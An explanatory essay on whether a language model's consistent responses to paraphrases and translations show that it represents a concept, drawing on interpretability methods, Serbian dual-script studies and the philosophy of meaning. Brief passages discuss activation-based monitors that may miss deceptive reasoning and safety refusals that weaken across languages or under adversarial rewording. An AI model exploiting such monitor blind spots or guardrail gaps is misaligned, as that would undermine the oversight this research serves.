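# Translation and Paraphrase Invariance as Evidence That a Model Represents a Concept

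## The inference from the same response to the same concept

Translation and paraphrase invariance is the tendency of a language model to respond the same way to a sentence, a rewording of it and its translation. Researchers who study the internal workings of these models often take this sameness as evidence that a model represents what the sentence means. Others draw a similar conclusion from a model's answers, when it answers a question correctly however they phrase it. This evidence is easy to gather, since it takes little more than a translator and access to the model, but it is harder to determine how much it supports.

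In an invented example, a researcher finds a unit in a model, a single number that the network computes as it reads. The number is high at "dog", the French "chien" and the Russian "собака", and stays near zero at every other word the researcher tries. One would naturally conclude that the unit detects dogs, or more carefully, the concept of a dog. The words' shared meaning can explain the response, but their letters hardly can, because the words have no spelling in common and the Russian one uses a different alphabet.

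If a model's response stays the same when the surface form of an input changes but its content does not, the inference is that the response depends on the content. The surface form is how a content is written, including its words, spelling, script, language, word order and layout. The conclusion is the *conceptual hypothesis*, the claim that a representation tracks a content and not the forms in which it appears. A *surface hypothesis* is any rival claim that the representation tracks words, spelling, style, layout or a list of these.

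The obvious alternative explanation for the dog unit is that the network learned a list of words. Dictionaries and language lessons print the three words side by side, and a network trained on such pages could learn to activate one unit for all three without grouping them under a concept. Another possibility is that the test sentences had something in common besides dogs. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) audits the internal features that models shared most consistently across six languages while solving problems. Several of these features fired on full stops and colons at the point where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. The answers were always numerals, so that point looks much the same in every language, and a detector for "colon before a number" passes a translation test perfectly. The audit examined only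 the token just before the answer, where punctuation is expected, so it doesn't show how common such features are elsewhere.

Russian speakers also call the @ sign "собака", which gives researchers a good way to tell the dog hypotheses apart. When someone spells out an email address, a unit that tracks the concept should stay low, whereas a unit that tracks the three strings should respond. This tests *discrimination*, which means that the response changes when the meaning changes, even if the surface form hardly does. Another test is the sentence "It barked at the postman and wagged its tail", which is about a dog but contains none of the listed words. The researcher has not yet run either test. How much the original observation supports the concept hypothesis depends on how well the rival hypotheses also predict it, and on whether the three words mean exactly the same thing.

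### Looking inside a model

A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a study of the workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, notes that the French word "contraire" spans more than one token. "Собака" may well span several too, and the dog unit would then have to respond to a sequence of fragments that mean nothing separately.

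The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and passes the list through a stack of *layers*, each of which revises it. At the tenth layer, the token "dog" might have the activations 0.3, −1.2 and several thousand more. Researchers looking for concepts often study the middle layers. For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) took activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract features there.

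A *feature* is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to some recognizable property of the input. The simplest candidate is a single neuron, but early researchers found neurons that seemed to mix unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the most famous one, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If information about dogs is spread across many neurons, a direction may pick it out where no single neuron does. A direction here is a weighted sum of neurons, such as 0.6 of one plus 0.8 of another. Opinion has lately moved back towards neurons. Cammarata now thinks people can understand most of them, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that certain neurons are as sparse a set of features as the learned kind. The question about the dog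 unit is the same whether the unit is a neuron or a direction.

The learned kind comes from a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that rewrites activations as a list of active features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train it to keep this list short and to rebuild the original activations from it. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token. One feature in that dictionary responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

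A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. They might train it on labelled activations from a thousand sentences about dogs and a thousand about other things, to find the weighting that best separates the two groups. Shone and Dunlap (2026) observe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that the trained tools all need a dictionary or labelled examples. If the examples about dogs are all short English sentences, the probe may have learned something about short English sentences instead of about dogs.

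Features and probes show what the activations contain, and researchers use interventions to find out what the activations cause. In *activation patching* they copy activations from one run of a model into another. Lindsey and colleagues did this with features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento". *Steering* means adding a vector to the activations to change the output. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum value, their model began to identify itself as the bridge.

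### Invariance and equivariance

The mathematics comes largely from image recognition, where people wanted to know whether a network's response survives turning the picture. Let *x* be a text and *f* whatever the researcher measures, such as the dog unit's activation or the model's answer. Let *T* be a *meaning-preserving change*: a paraphrase, translation, change of script or change of format meant to leave the content as it was. Then *f* is invariant to *T* when, for every *x*,

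f(T(x)) = f(x).

*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) gives this definition and extends it to a set of changes, requiring that *f* have the same value under all of them. For the dog unit, the set would be leaving the input in English, translating it into French and translating it into Russian.

The term "invariance" fits translation and paraphrase a little loosely. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) defines invariance for a *group* of transformations, each of which has an inverse that undoes it exactly. Turning a picture by ninety degrees and back restores it, but translating a sentence into Russian and back into English usually changes it somewhat.

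Exact equality is also too much to ask. The dog unit might read 8.1 at "dog", 7.4 at "chien" and 6.9 at "собака", and nobody would reject it for that. The approximate version replaces equality with a similarity measure *s*, on which 1 means identical, and a tolerance ε, and requires that for most texts

s(f(T(x)), f(x)) ≥ 1 − ε.

Invariance comes in degrees. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) measures it for each feature and averages the results over a layer. This average can mislead. A layer may score one half because every feature is half invariant, or because half the features are fully invariant and the rest not at all.

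A unit that never responds to anything satisfies both definitions perfectly. In the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, roughly 65% of the features never activated over a sample of ten million tokens, so those features were all invariant under translation on that sample. Invariance is therefore informative only if the unit also responds differently to different concepts.

Often one does not want the output to stay the same. A French question should get a French answer. Here the relevant property is *equivariance*, in which the output changes in step with the input:

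f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)),

where *T′* is a change to the output that corresponds to *T*. Ask a model for the opposite of "small" and it should answer "large"; ask in French for the opposite of "petit" and it should answer "grand". *T* translates the question and *T′* translates the answer. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) treats invariance as the special case in which *T′* does nothing. It also requires the same *T′* to work for every input. Without that condition the definition would be nearly empty, because for any single pair of outputs one can always make up a change that leads from the one to the other.

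Some parts of a model can be invariant while others are equivariant. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku this same task, finding the opposite of "small", in English, French and Chinese. They describe a combination of language-invariant and language-equivariant circuits, in which the three languages share a core while other features track the language of the prompt and help select the right output word. A researcher who compared only the three output words would therefore mistake correct behaviour for a failure.

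### Measuring how alike two responses are

For lists of active features the usual measure is *Jaccard overlap*, the number of features two texts share divided by the number active in either. *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) prints two lists small enough to work through by hand, each standing for a class of things:

| Feature number | Activation in first list | Activation in second list |
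|---|---|---|
| 1072 | 43.3 | – |
| 6213 | – | 87.9 |
| 8920 | – | 235.3 |
| 9664 | 43.5 | 60.5 |
| 15978 | 19.9 | 50.6 |
| 16097 | – | 59.7 |

Features 9664 and 15978 are active in both lists, and six features are active in at least one, so the Jaccard overlap is 2/6, or about 0.33.

*Cosine similarity*, unlike Jaccard overlap, takes into account how strongly each feature fires. It treats each column as an arrow in six-dimensional space, with a zero wherever a feature is inactive, and measures the angle between the arrows. To compute the score, one multiplies the two numbers in each row, adds the products and divides by the product of the arrows' lengths. Arrows that point the same way score 1 and arrows at right angles score 0. The two columns above score only about 0.2, mainly because the strongest feature in the second, number 8920, is missing from the first. Cosine similarity also works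 on raw activations, which come with no list of features.

Whether 0.33 is high depends on the *baseline*, the similarity between texts with unrelated meanings. An overlap of 0.33 between translations would mean almost nothing if unrelated texts scored 0.30, but it would be striking if they scored 0.05. Lindsey and colleagues therefore record which features fire anywhere in a paragraph and in its translation, compute the overlap for each layer, and compare it with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. This comparison accounts for features that any English text would share with any French one. The choice of languages also matters. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), which uses Jaccard overlap to compare whole languages by the features they share, finds that languages with high scores tend to be related.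 Related languages also share vocabulary and spelling, so a high score between two of them is weaker evidence of shared meaning than the same score between English and Chinese.

*Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares whole collections of texts. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) to compare neural networks. Suppose a researcher has a hundred English sentences and their French translations. She measures how similar the activations for each English sentence are to those for every other English sentence, and records the results in a hundred-by-hundred table. She makes a second table from the French sentences. She then centres both tables to remove average offsets, and CKA measures how well they agree on a scale from 0 to 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains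 the score as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, so CKA applies the previous measure to patterns of similarity. A high score means that if the sentence about a dog lies near the one about a wolf and far from the one about income tax in English, it does so in French too.

Kornblith and colleagues chose a measure, CKA, that does not change when one rotates all the activations in a collection. This is sensible for comparing two separately trained networks, since the same neuron may not have the same role in both. Here it is a limitation, because CKA cannot distinguish invariance from equivariance. If the French activations were an exact rotation of the English ones, CKA would be 1, even though there might be no unit that responds to both "dog" and "chien". In the terms of the previous section, this would be equivariance, with the rotation as *T′*.

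### Behaviour and internal representation

A model's behaviour is invariant when it gives the same answer in English and in Russian, while part of its internal representation is invariant when the dog unit takes the same value in both. Neither kind of invariance implies the other, though people readily infer one from the other.

Invariant behaviour does not imply invariant internals, because many internal states lead to one output. A yes-or-no question allows two answers, and an enormous number of activation patterns end in "yes". A model might hold a fact twice over, once in a form that only English questions reach and once in a form that only Russian questions reach, and answer correctly both times. Kornblith and colleagues give a piece of algebra that makes the general point exactly. Let *X* be the activations at some layer and *W* the weights by which the next layer multiplies them. Now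 multiply the activations by any invertible matrix *A* and the weights by its inverse. Since

(XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW,

the next layer receives just what it received before. The altered network gives the same output as the original on every possible input, although its activations at that layer may look nothing like the original's. No behavioural test could ever separate the two. The algebra concerns two networks and not one network reading two languages, but it does show that outputs fail to fix what lies behind them.

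Partial internal invariance does not guarantee invariant behaviour. Complete invariance would, because if every activation at some layer were identical for the English and the Russian text, at every token, the later layers would receive the same input and produce the same output (leaving aside any randomness in how the model picks its words). But nobody finds complete invariance, and the two texts often don't even have the same number of tokens. Researchers find that one feature stays the same, or that an overlap score is well above its baseline, while everything else can differ. For example, the dog unit could respond equally in both languages while the model answers questions about dog breeds correctly in English and badly in Russian, perhaps because the link from the unit to the Russian words for breeds is weak, or because no later layer uses the unit.

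### Where people rely on it

This matters because people apply their conclusions to texts they have not tested. A researcher looks at some passages that activate a feature, writes a label such as "deception", and then applies that label whenever the feature fires. Lindsey and colleagues call their own labels "very rough interpretations". In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that pushes a model towards the word "John" in two quite different contexts, one about the author of the fourth Gospel and one about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

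For anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm, the worse problem is that it may not fire on text where it should. Templeton and colleagues could measure how well the text that activates a feature fits its label, but had more difficulty measuring how reliably the feature fires on all the text that fits. As a basic check, they ran the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge through the model in various languages, and the feature responded strongly each time. This result is reassuring for the bridge feature, but it covers only a small sample of the ways to refer to the bridge, and a bridge is a much easier case than deception. Demand for such alarms is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic wants monitors that inspect activations directly, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing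 it down.

Relying on test scores or refusals means inferring from the wordings on a test to the wordings that users will type. In December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), to help users and decision-makers choose a model. The index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. One of its five component tests checks whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques, so the company does not assume that a model that refuses one version of a request will refuse the next. It is also hard to guess which versions will get through. Koyejo (2026) reports in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with far less training text.

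## When two texts mean the same

The definition of invariance assumes that the change *T* preserves meaning. When a bad translation changes the meaning, the test favours crude representations over precise ones. For example, a translator might render "The dog may bite" with a sentence meaning that the dog will bite. A unit that tracks how likely the bite is should then respond differently to the two sentences, and a researcher who expects no difference will record a failure. A unit too crude to register the distinction will respond the same way to both sentences and pass.

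Philosophers have long disagreed about whether two texts ever mean exactly the same thing and, if so, what the texts share. Much of the debate is about reports of what people believe, because small differences in wording seem to matter most there.

### What survives translation

In 1950 the logician Alonzo Church used translation to argue that what a person believes is not a sentence. His target was Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to explain belief without *propositions*, the abstract contents that sentences in different languages supposedly share. Take the belief report "Columbus believed that the world is round". On Carnap's analysis, this means roughly that Columbus was disposed to say yes to the English sentence "The world is round", if only because he would say yes to a synonymous sentence in a language he knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Church sets out the argument,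 which runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the belief report and Carnap's analysis mean the same.
2. Translate both into German. The belief report becomes "Columbus glaubte, dass die Welt rund ist". The analysis keeps its English quotation, because it is about an English sentence.
3. Translation preserves meaning, so the German belief report and the German analysis must also mean the same.
4. They do not. A German who knows no English learns from the belief report what Columbus thought about the world, and from the analysis only that he would have agreed to some foreign words.

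The supposition is therefore false. Church also made the point without translating anything. The word "round" means round only by an accident of English. If English speakers had swapped the meanings of "round" and "square", a man who agreed to "The world is round" would have believed that the world is square. Inferring his belief from his agreement therefore requires a fact about English that Carnap's analysis leaves out. Carnap replied that by "English" he meant the language with exactly its present rules of meaning, which include that fact. Church granted that this might remove the objection, but he pointed out that a German using the same method would mention a German sentence and so arrive at a different analysis of the same belief.

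The main objection is to step 4, where Church infers a difference in meaning from a difference in what a reader learns. Felappi (2014), in *In Defence of Sententialism*, imagines two English speakers who hear the sentence "Pierre said 'La neve è bianca'". Only one knows Italian, so only she learns what Pierre said about snow. Yet both heard the same sentence and fully understood it as English. She learns more because the quotation displays Pierre's words, which she can understand. The German reader in Church's argument may be in the same position as the listener who doesn't know Italian. This seems to block step 4 as Church stated it, but it doesn't show that beliefs are relations to sentences.

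If Church is right, there are contents that belong to no language, and we can state the conceptual hypothesis as the claim that a representation tracks one of them. If he is wrong, translation tests can still go ahead, since Carnap also needed sentences of different languages to be synonymous. Either way, sentences about words make bad test items. To put "'Dog' has three letters" into French, a translator must either keep the English word or write "chien" and change the number to five. Nathan Salmon points out in *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief* that Church means literal translation, which preserves semantic content, whereas a working translator may care more about keeping a joke funny.

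### How fine-grained meaning is

Saying that two sentences share a content leaves open how much they must have in common. In 1892 Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's *reference*, the thing it stands for, from its *sense*, the way it presents that thing. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, retells Frege's example from geometry. Three lines, *a*, *b* and *c*, each join a corner of a triangle to the midpoint of the opposite side. "The point where *a* meets *b*" and "the point where *b* meets *c*" refer to the same point, but a reader can understand both phrases without knowing this.

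Belief reports are sensitive to this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* gives the example of Lois Lane, who believes that Superman is strong but does not believe that Clark Kent is strong, although they are the same man. Frege explained this by proposing that a name after "believes that" refers to its usual sense, and that the two names differ in sense.

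A researcher therefore has to decide which kind of sameness a test requires. Replacing "Superman" with "Clark Kent" in "Superman is strong" keeps the sentence true but changes the thought it expresses. A feature that responds only to "Superman" may represent him under one description, while a feature that responds to both names may represent the man himself. Wahle defines paraphrases as texts with the same meaning, but also likens them to Frege's different ways of presenting one thing. By Frege's standard, such texts would differ in sense, so Wahle's looser notion is better suited to detecting plagiarism, one of the thesis's applications, than to testing for concepts. But requiring the same sense may be too strict, because people associate different things with a name like "Bob Smith" and it is hard to find one sense they all share.

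In 1950 Benson Mates raised a puzzle that affects even synonyms, which "lawyer" and "attorney" are assumed to be here. Nobody doubts that anyone who believes lawyers are rich believes lawyers are rich. But some philosophers do doubt that anyone who believes lawyers are rich believes attorneys are rich. Replacing the last "lawyers" with "attorneys" in the "Nobody doubts" sentence therefore makes it false. This is so even if the philosophers are wrong, because the sentence is only about whether anyone doubts.

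Church replied with another translation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications of the Logistic Method* explains. German has no single word for "fortnight", so a German translator renders "a fortnight" and "a period of fourteen days" identically. Mates's two sentences, if built from these phrases, have the same German translation, which cannot be both true and false. Church concluded that the philosophers doubt something about the English words and mistake it for a doubt about lawyers or fortnights. Tyler Burge objected that any English speaker knows that "attorney" applies to attorneys, so a doubt about the word leads back to a doubt about the people. The encyclopedia rejects this, because what "attorney" applies to is a fact about English that someone might not know. But it concedes that Church never explained how people who understand English, as Mates's philosophers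 do, could have the doubt.

It is safest not to swap synonyms after words like "believes" and "doubts". Church's example also illustrates a problem for experimental design. A translator may render both "fortnight" and "fourteen days" as the same German string, and a model's identical responses to identical strings are not evidence that it represents the concept.

### Whether there is a correct translation

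W. V. O. Quine denied that there is any fact about which translation is correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his thought experiment, in which a linguist meets a speaker of a wholly unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. The speaker agrees when there is a rabbit and disagrees when there is an owl. But wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, so a rival linguist who translates "Gavagai" as "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part" predicts the same answers.

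An obvious way to test whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part" is to point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Since an ear and a foot are different parts, a "yes" seems to favour "rabbit". Quine answered that the linguist must first translate "is the same as", and the native expression might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen the objection to Quine. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard defended him, arguing that a linguist can always keep the rival translation by changing how other words are translated, however odd the result.

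Noam Chomsky thought Quine's argument showed only that evidence never settles a theory completely. The same is true of theories about trees, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that even a complete theory of the physical world would leave translation unsettled. Since he held that physical facts fix all the facts there are, he inferred that there is no fact about which translation is correct. Other critics object that people would then not know what they themselves mean, which is very hard to accept. Quine did allow that translation works in practice. The linguist assumes that the speaker thinks much as she does, and chooses "rabbit" as the translation.

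That is good enough for choosing test sentences, but the gavagai case limits what a positive result can show. A unit that responds to "dog", "chien" and "собака" would also respond to all three if it tracked undetached dog-parts. Adding Chinese and Swahili would not help, because dogs and undetached dog-parts occur together whatever the language. Translation can provide evidence that a unit tracks the same thing across languages, but it cannot show which thing that is. On Quine's view, examining the network could not show this either, since activations are physical facts like any others. On Chomsky's view, better experiments could at least narrow the options, and interpretability researchers work as if he were right.

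### Which changes are safest

Practical tests use five kinds of change, which the table lists from most to least likely to preserve meaning. This order holds for typical cases, but a careful translation can preserve meaning better than a careless paraphrase.

| Change | Why the meaning usually survives | A case where it shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Script | A rule replaces the letters and leaves the words alone | Without tone marks, romanised Chinese has "mai" for both "buy" and "sell" |
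| Spelling noise | Readers recover the intended word | "The water is now safe" becomes "The water is not safe" |
| Paraphrase | One reader can compare both texts in one language | "Some patients may relapse" becomes "Some patients will relapse" |
| Translation | A translator looks for the nearest equivalent | English "you" has to become the familiar "tu" or the formal "vous" in French |
| Format | The question keeps its subject | "Name a mammal that lays eggs" allows "platypus", but a list of options may offer only the echidna |

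Spelling noise preserves meaning more reliably than paraphrase because most typing errors produce a non-word that is easy to correct. A paraphrase replaces real words with other real words, and whether they are equivalent can depend on the context. Wahle notes that "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" mean nearly the same thing, but someone who dislikes chihuahuas may love dogs in general.

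Translation adds a further difficulty because languages differ in what they force a speaker to specify. In Serbian a man says "bio sam umoran" for "I was tired" and a woman says "bila sam umorna", so a translator working from English has to guess the speaker's sex. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she", so a translator working from Turkish into English has to guess which is meant. Some terms also have no direct equivalent. A phrase can translate "fortnight", but Russian has no everyday word for blue in general, only "синий" for darker blues and "голубой" for lighter ones, so the translator of "a blue car" must choose between them even though the original doesn't specify the shade.

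Change of format comes last because it alters the task even when the question's wording stays the same. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, so the reader can reach it by elimination. If a model answers the multiple-choice version correctly and the open-ended version wrongly, it may represent the content equally well both times and fail only at producing the answer without options to choose from.

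### Why researchers use Serbian

Serbian speakers write their language in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. The word for "dog" is "pas" in Latin script and "пас" in Cyrillic. These are the same word, so they have exactly the same meaning, which may not be true of "dog" and the French "chien". But they are different inputs to a language model. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, reports that the two scripts share no tokens in Gemma, a family of open models from Google.

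Other pairs of scripts offer less control than the two used for Serbian, since Serbs write in both. Hindi and Urdu are closely related and use different scripts, but their vocabularies differ and there is no clean mapping between them. Converting Hindi into Latin letters would keep the vocabulary, but *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) points out that models rarely encounter such text, so the conversion changes both the script and how natural the text is.

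Serbian is still only close to ideal. Conversion is safest from Cyrillic to Latin, the direction used in the later paper. The Latin pair "nj" usually stands for the single Cyrillic letter "њ", but in "injekcija" (injection) it stands for two letters, so a program converting Latin to Cyrillic needs a list of exceptions. A more serious problem is that models may not handle the two scripts equally well. Karne's earlier paper describes them as about equally common in everyday life, whereas the later one cites an estimate of roughly 70 to 30 in favour of Latin. The same sentence also takes about 15% more tokens in Cyrillic. Both papers find that the two versions of a sentence activate far more of the same features than unrelated sentences do, but where a model responds differently to the two versions, the cause may be unfamiliarity with one script and can hardly be a difference in meaning.

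### How researchers check equivalence

No rule guarantees that a paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original, so someone has to read it. For the later study, Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 reworded each English sentence, then translated the rewording into Russian and Cyrillic Serbian. Its instructions were to keep gender, tense and the strength of claims, so that "sometimes" would not become "often" and an "outbreak" would not become an "epidemic".

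Two native speakers of each language then compared paraphrases with the originals. Each checked 200 pairs, including 100 that the other also checked. They judged whether the paraphrase had the same meaning as the original and whether it read naturally. Faults such as a flipped negation, a changed number, a missing name or a swapped subject and object counted as changes in meaning. If a paraphrase failed either test, they corrected it.

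| Language | Accepted without correction | Failed on meaning, of 300 | Same verdict on the 100 shared pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.0% | 11 | 100 |
| Russian | 90.7% | 10 | 89 |
| Serbian | 70.7% | 74 | 77 |

The Russian paraphrases were also translated and lost the meaning no more often than the English ones, so translation alone does not explain the Serbian figure. Karne attributes it to rougher machine-written Serbian. The number of corrections also depends on the rule Karne used, which was to correct a paraphrase if either validator objected. Of the 100 Serbian pairs that both validators read, both objected to 14 and only one objected to another 23, so requiring both to object would have cut the corrections from 37 to 14. The validators were also told to accept differences of style, so a paraphrase could become somewhat more formal and still pass. That is reasonable for a study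 of factual content, but it would be a mistake in a study of features for politeness.

Human checking is slow and costs money, so many researchers prefer an automatic filter. Karne filtered paraphrases with LaBSE before the validators saw them. LaBSE is a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, an *embedding*, so that sentences in different languages can be compared by cosine similarity. A paraphrase had to score at least 0.80 against its original. About a third of the English paraphrases needed more than one attempt to pass, but all 74 of the Serbian paraphrases that the validators failed on meaning had passed the filter. The average score was 0.937 in English and 0.919 in Serbian, a much smaller difference than the validators found.

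LaBSE's training explains much of this. Its developers trained it to place a sentence closer to its translation than to other sentences, most of which are about different topics. A model can do this well by matching topics, without distinguishing whether a committee approved or rejected a budget. A researcher could test the filter on a pair of sentences that differ in this way. If the pair passes, the researcher should raise the threshold or abandon the filter.

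Using LaBSE here is also somewhat circular. It is a neural network trained to respond similarly to translations, and whether such similarity reflects sameness of meaning is the question under study. If neither LaBSE nor the model under test distinguishes "may" from "will", the bad pair passes the filter, the model responds identically to both sentences, and the researcher counts this as invariance. In the earlier paper, Karne used LaBSE to confirm that Serbian sentences mean the same in both scripts. The conversion rule already guaranteed that, so the high scores are better evidence about LaBSE than about the sentences.

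Errors that the filter misses can also distort comparisons between languages. If Karne had relied on LaBSE alone, about a quarter of the Serbian paraphrases would have changed the original meaning, compared with about one in thirty in English and Russian. A model that tracked meaning accurately would then have looked less consistent in Serbian than in the other two languages.

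## What separates a concept from a list of forms

The dog unit responds to "dog", "chien" and "собака", but so would a unit that had merely learned those three strings. Testing more languages does not by itself distinguish the two, because a unit could have learned a longer list that includes every word tested. Philosophers of mind worked on almost the same problem in the 1980s, when several tried to explain in physical terms how a brain state can be about one thing and not another. They never agreed on an answer, but their proposals suggest what researchers should look for besides the same response to different words.

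Much of this work starts from error. Smoke is a sign of fire only where something is burning, so it can't be a false sign, but a thought about fire can be false. Egan's *How to think about mental content* quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that only a system that can misrepresent has "something approximating meaning". The rival hypotheses about the dog unit differ on which responses are errors. Suppose the unit fires at "собака" in an email address, where the word stands for the @ sign. This response is an error if the unit represents dogs, but correct if it represents the list, because the string is on the list.

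### Many routes to one thing

Dretske's "Misrepresentation" (1986) discusses a very simple detector, the tiny magnets inside certain ocean bacteria that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards, so a bacterium that swims along it leaves the surface water, where oxygen would kill it, and reaches the safer sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead it up to its death. This is a mistake if the magnets' job is to point towards water without oxygen, but not if their job is to point along the local magnetic field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why evolution does not obviously settle which job they have. The bacteria's ancestors found water without oxygen by following the field, so natural selection favoured both at once.

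Dretske concluded that a detector with a single route to a distant thing does not clearly represent that thing rather than the nearby signal. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, suggests that he gave up too early. If the magnetic field had been unrelated to oxygen, there would be no reason to expect bacteria to evolve magnets, so any explanation of why they have them must mention more than the field. Dretske's answer to this sort of point was that the magnets help the bacteria avoid oxygen *by* indicating the field, so their function is still to indicate the field. The same dispute arises over whether a unit that responds only to the English word "dog" represents dogs or just the three letters.

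Different kinds of input can also trigger the same internal state. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* gives the example of a kangaroo rat that can either hear or see a rattlesnake, where each is enough to trigger the same state. The natural candidate for what the state is about is the snake, which produces both the sound and the sight. The state is not about either of those, since the other triggers it just as well. This is the best argument for translation tests, since "dog" and "собака" are different inputs that activate the same unit.

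If either the sound or the sight of a rattlesnake triggers the same internal state in a rat, that state could still be about "this sound or that sight" rather than about rattlesnakes. Adding a third or fourth trigger only makes the list longer. Dretske answered that some animals can keep learning new signals. If a certain smell regularly accompanies rattlesnakes, the rat can learn to react to that too, and later to other signals. Because the list can keep changing, only "rattlesnake" describes what triggers the state throughout the rat's life.

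Slater objects that this argument depends on an ambiguity. An animal might be able to learn new signals but have only ever met one. If Dretske requires the signals actually to change over time, this animal fails the requirement despite its ability to learn. If he requires only that they could change, it is hard to see why a change that never happened should stop the state from being about the one signal. Garson's version of the argument avoids the problem. The learning mechanism has the function of producing the state in response to *whatever* signals it picks up, so a fixed list is the wrong description even for an animal that has met only one. An opponent might say that "whatever signals it picks up" is still a description of signals. The best reply is probably that one has to mention snakes to explain why the animal picks up these signals and ignores others.

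An easier way to dismiss the list is to prefer the simpler description. Garson attributes a rule like this to Peter Schulte, that a perceptual state represents its least list-like normal cause, and calls it ad hoc. Someone who labels a unit "dog" because this is neater than naming three strings follows much the same rule. Neatness is weak support for the label when the list has only three members. Dretske's requirement, by contrast, may be too strong, since it seems to rule out representations that an animal has from birth. He appears to have dropped it as a general condition by 1988.

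Even if the argument works, it answers only one of two questions about what a model represents. Garson separates the question of whether a toad's brain cells represent a worm or the worm's image on the retina from the question of how they represent the worm, whether as a worm, a snack, or a small long thing moving lengthwise. Extra routes help only with the first question. The choice between a dog and Quine's undetached dog-parts falls under the second, so no number of languages can settle it. A model trained only on text has also had no direct contact with dogs, so the cautious conclusion is that its unit tracks the meaning the words share. That conclusion doesn't depend on whether text can connect a model to actual animals.

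### Mistaking a fox for a dog

Jerry Fodor worried about lists of different things, whereas Dretske had considered a list of signals for one thing. When someone sees a fox far away in bad light and thinks "dog", we would normally say they mistook the fox for a dog. But if a mental state means whatever reliably causes it, then this one means "dog or fox", because foxes in bad light cause it too, and the person was right. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*.

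If a unit that fires on "dog" also fires on "wolf", a researcher can say that it represents dogs and sometimes misfires, or that it represents both dogs and wolves and never misfires. *Covariance II*, a discussion of Fodor's theory, pairs this problem with the opposite one, that not every cat causes the thought of a cat. The equivalent in a model would be a unit whose activation stays low on some text about dogs.

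Knowing how a state arose is only limited help in deciding what it represents. Suppose a teacher shows a student only dogs until the student has the idea. Fodor pointed out that a fox would have triggered the same state if one had appeared during the lessons, so we could equally say that the student learned "dog or fox". Replying that the teacher meant dogs explains the student's meaning by appealing to the teacher's.

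Fodor's own solution, *asymmetric dependence*, looks at which causes depend on which. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives, a state means dog if:

1. it is a law that dogs cause the state;
2. whatever else causes it, such as foxes, does so only because dogs do, while dogs would cause it even if those other things did not;
3. this dependence holds at a single moment, and is not just a matter of which came first.

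Foxes trigger the state because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs stopped triggering it, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped, dogs would still trigger it. The last condition is meant to exclude cases like Pavlov's, where a bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier. Nobody thinks that salivating means food in the way that a thought does.

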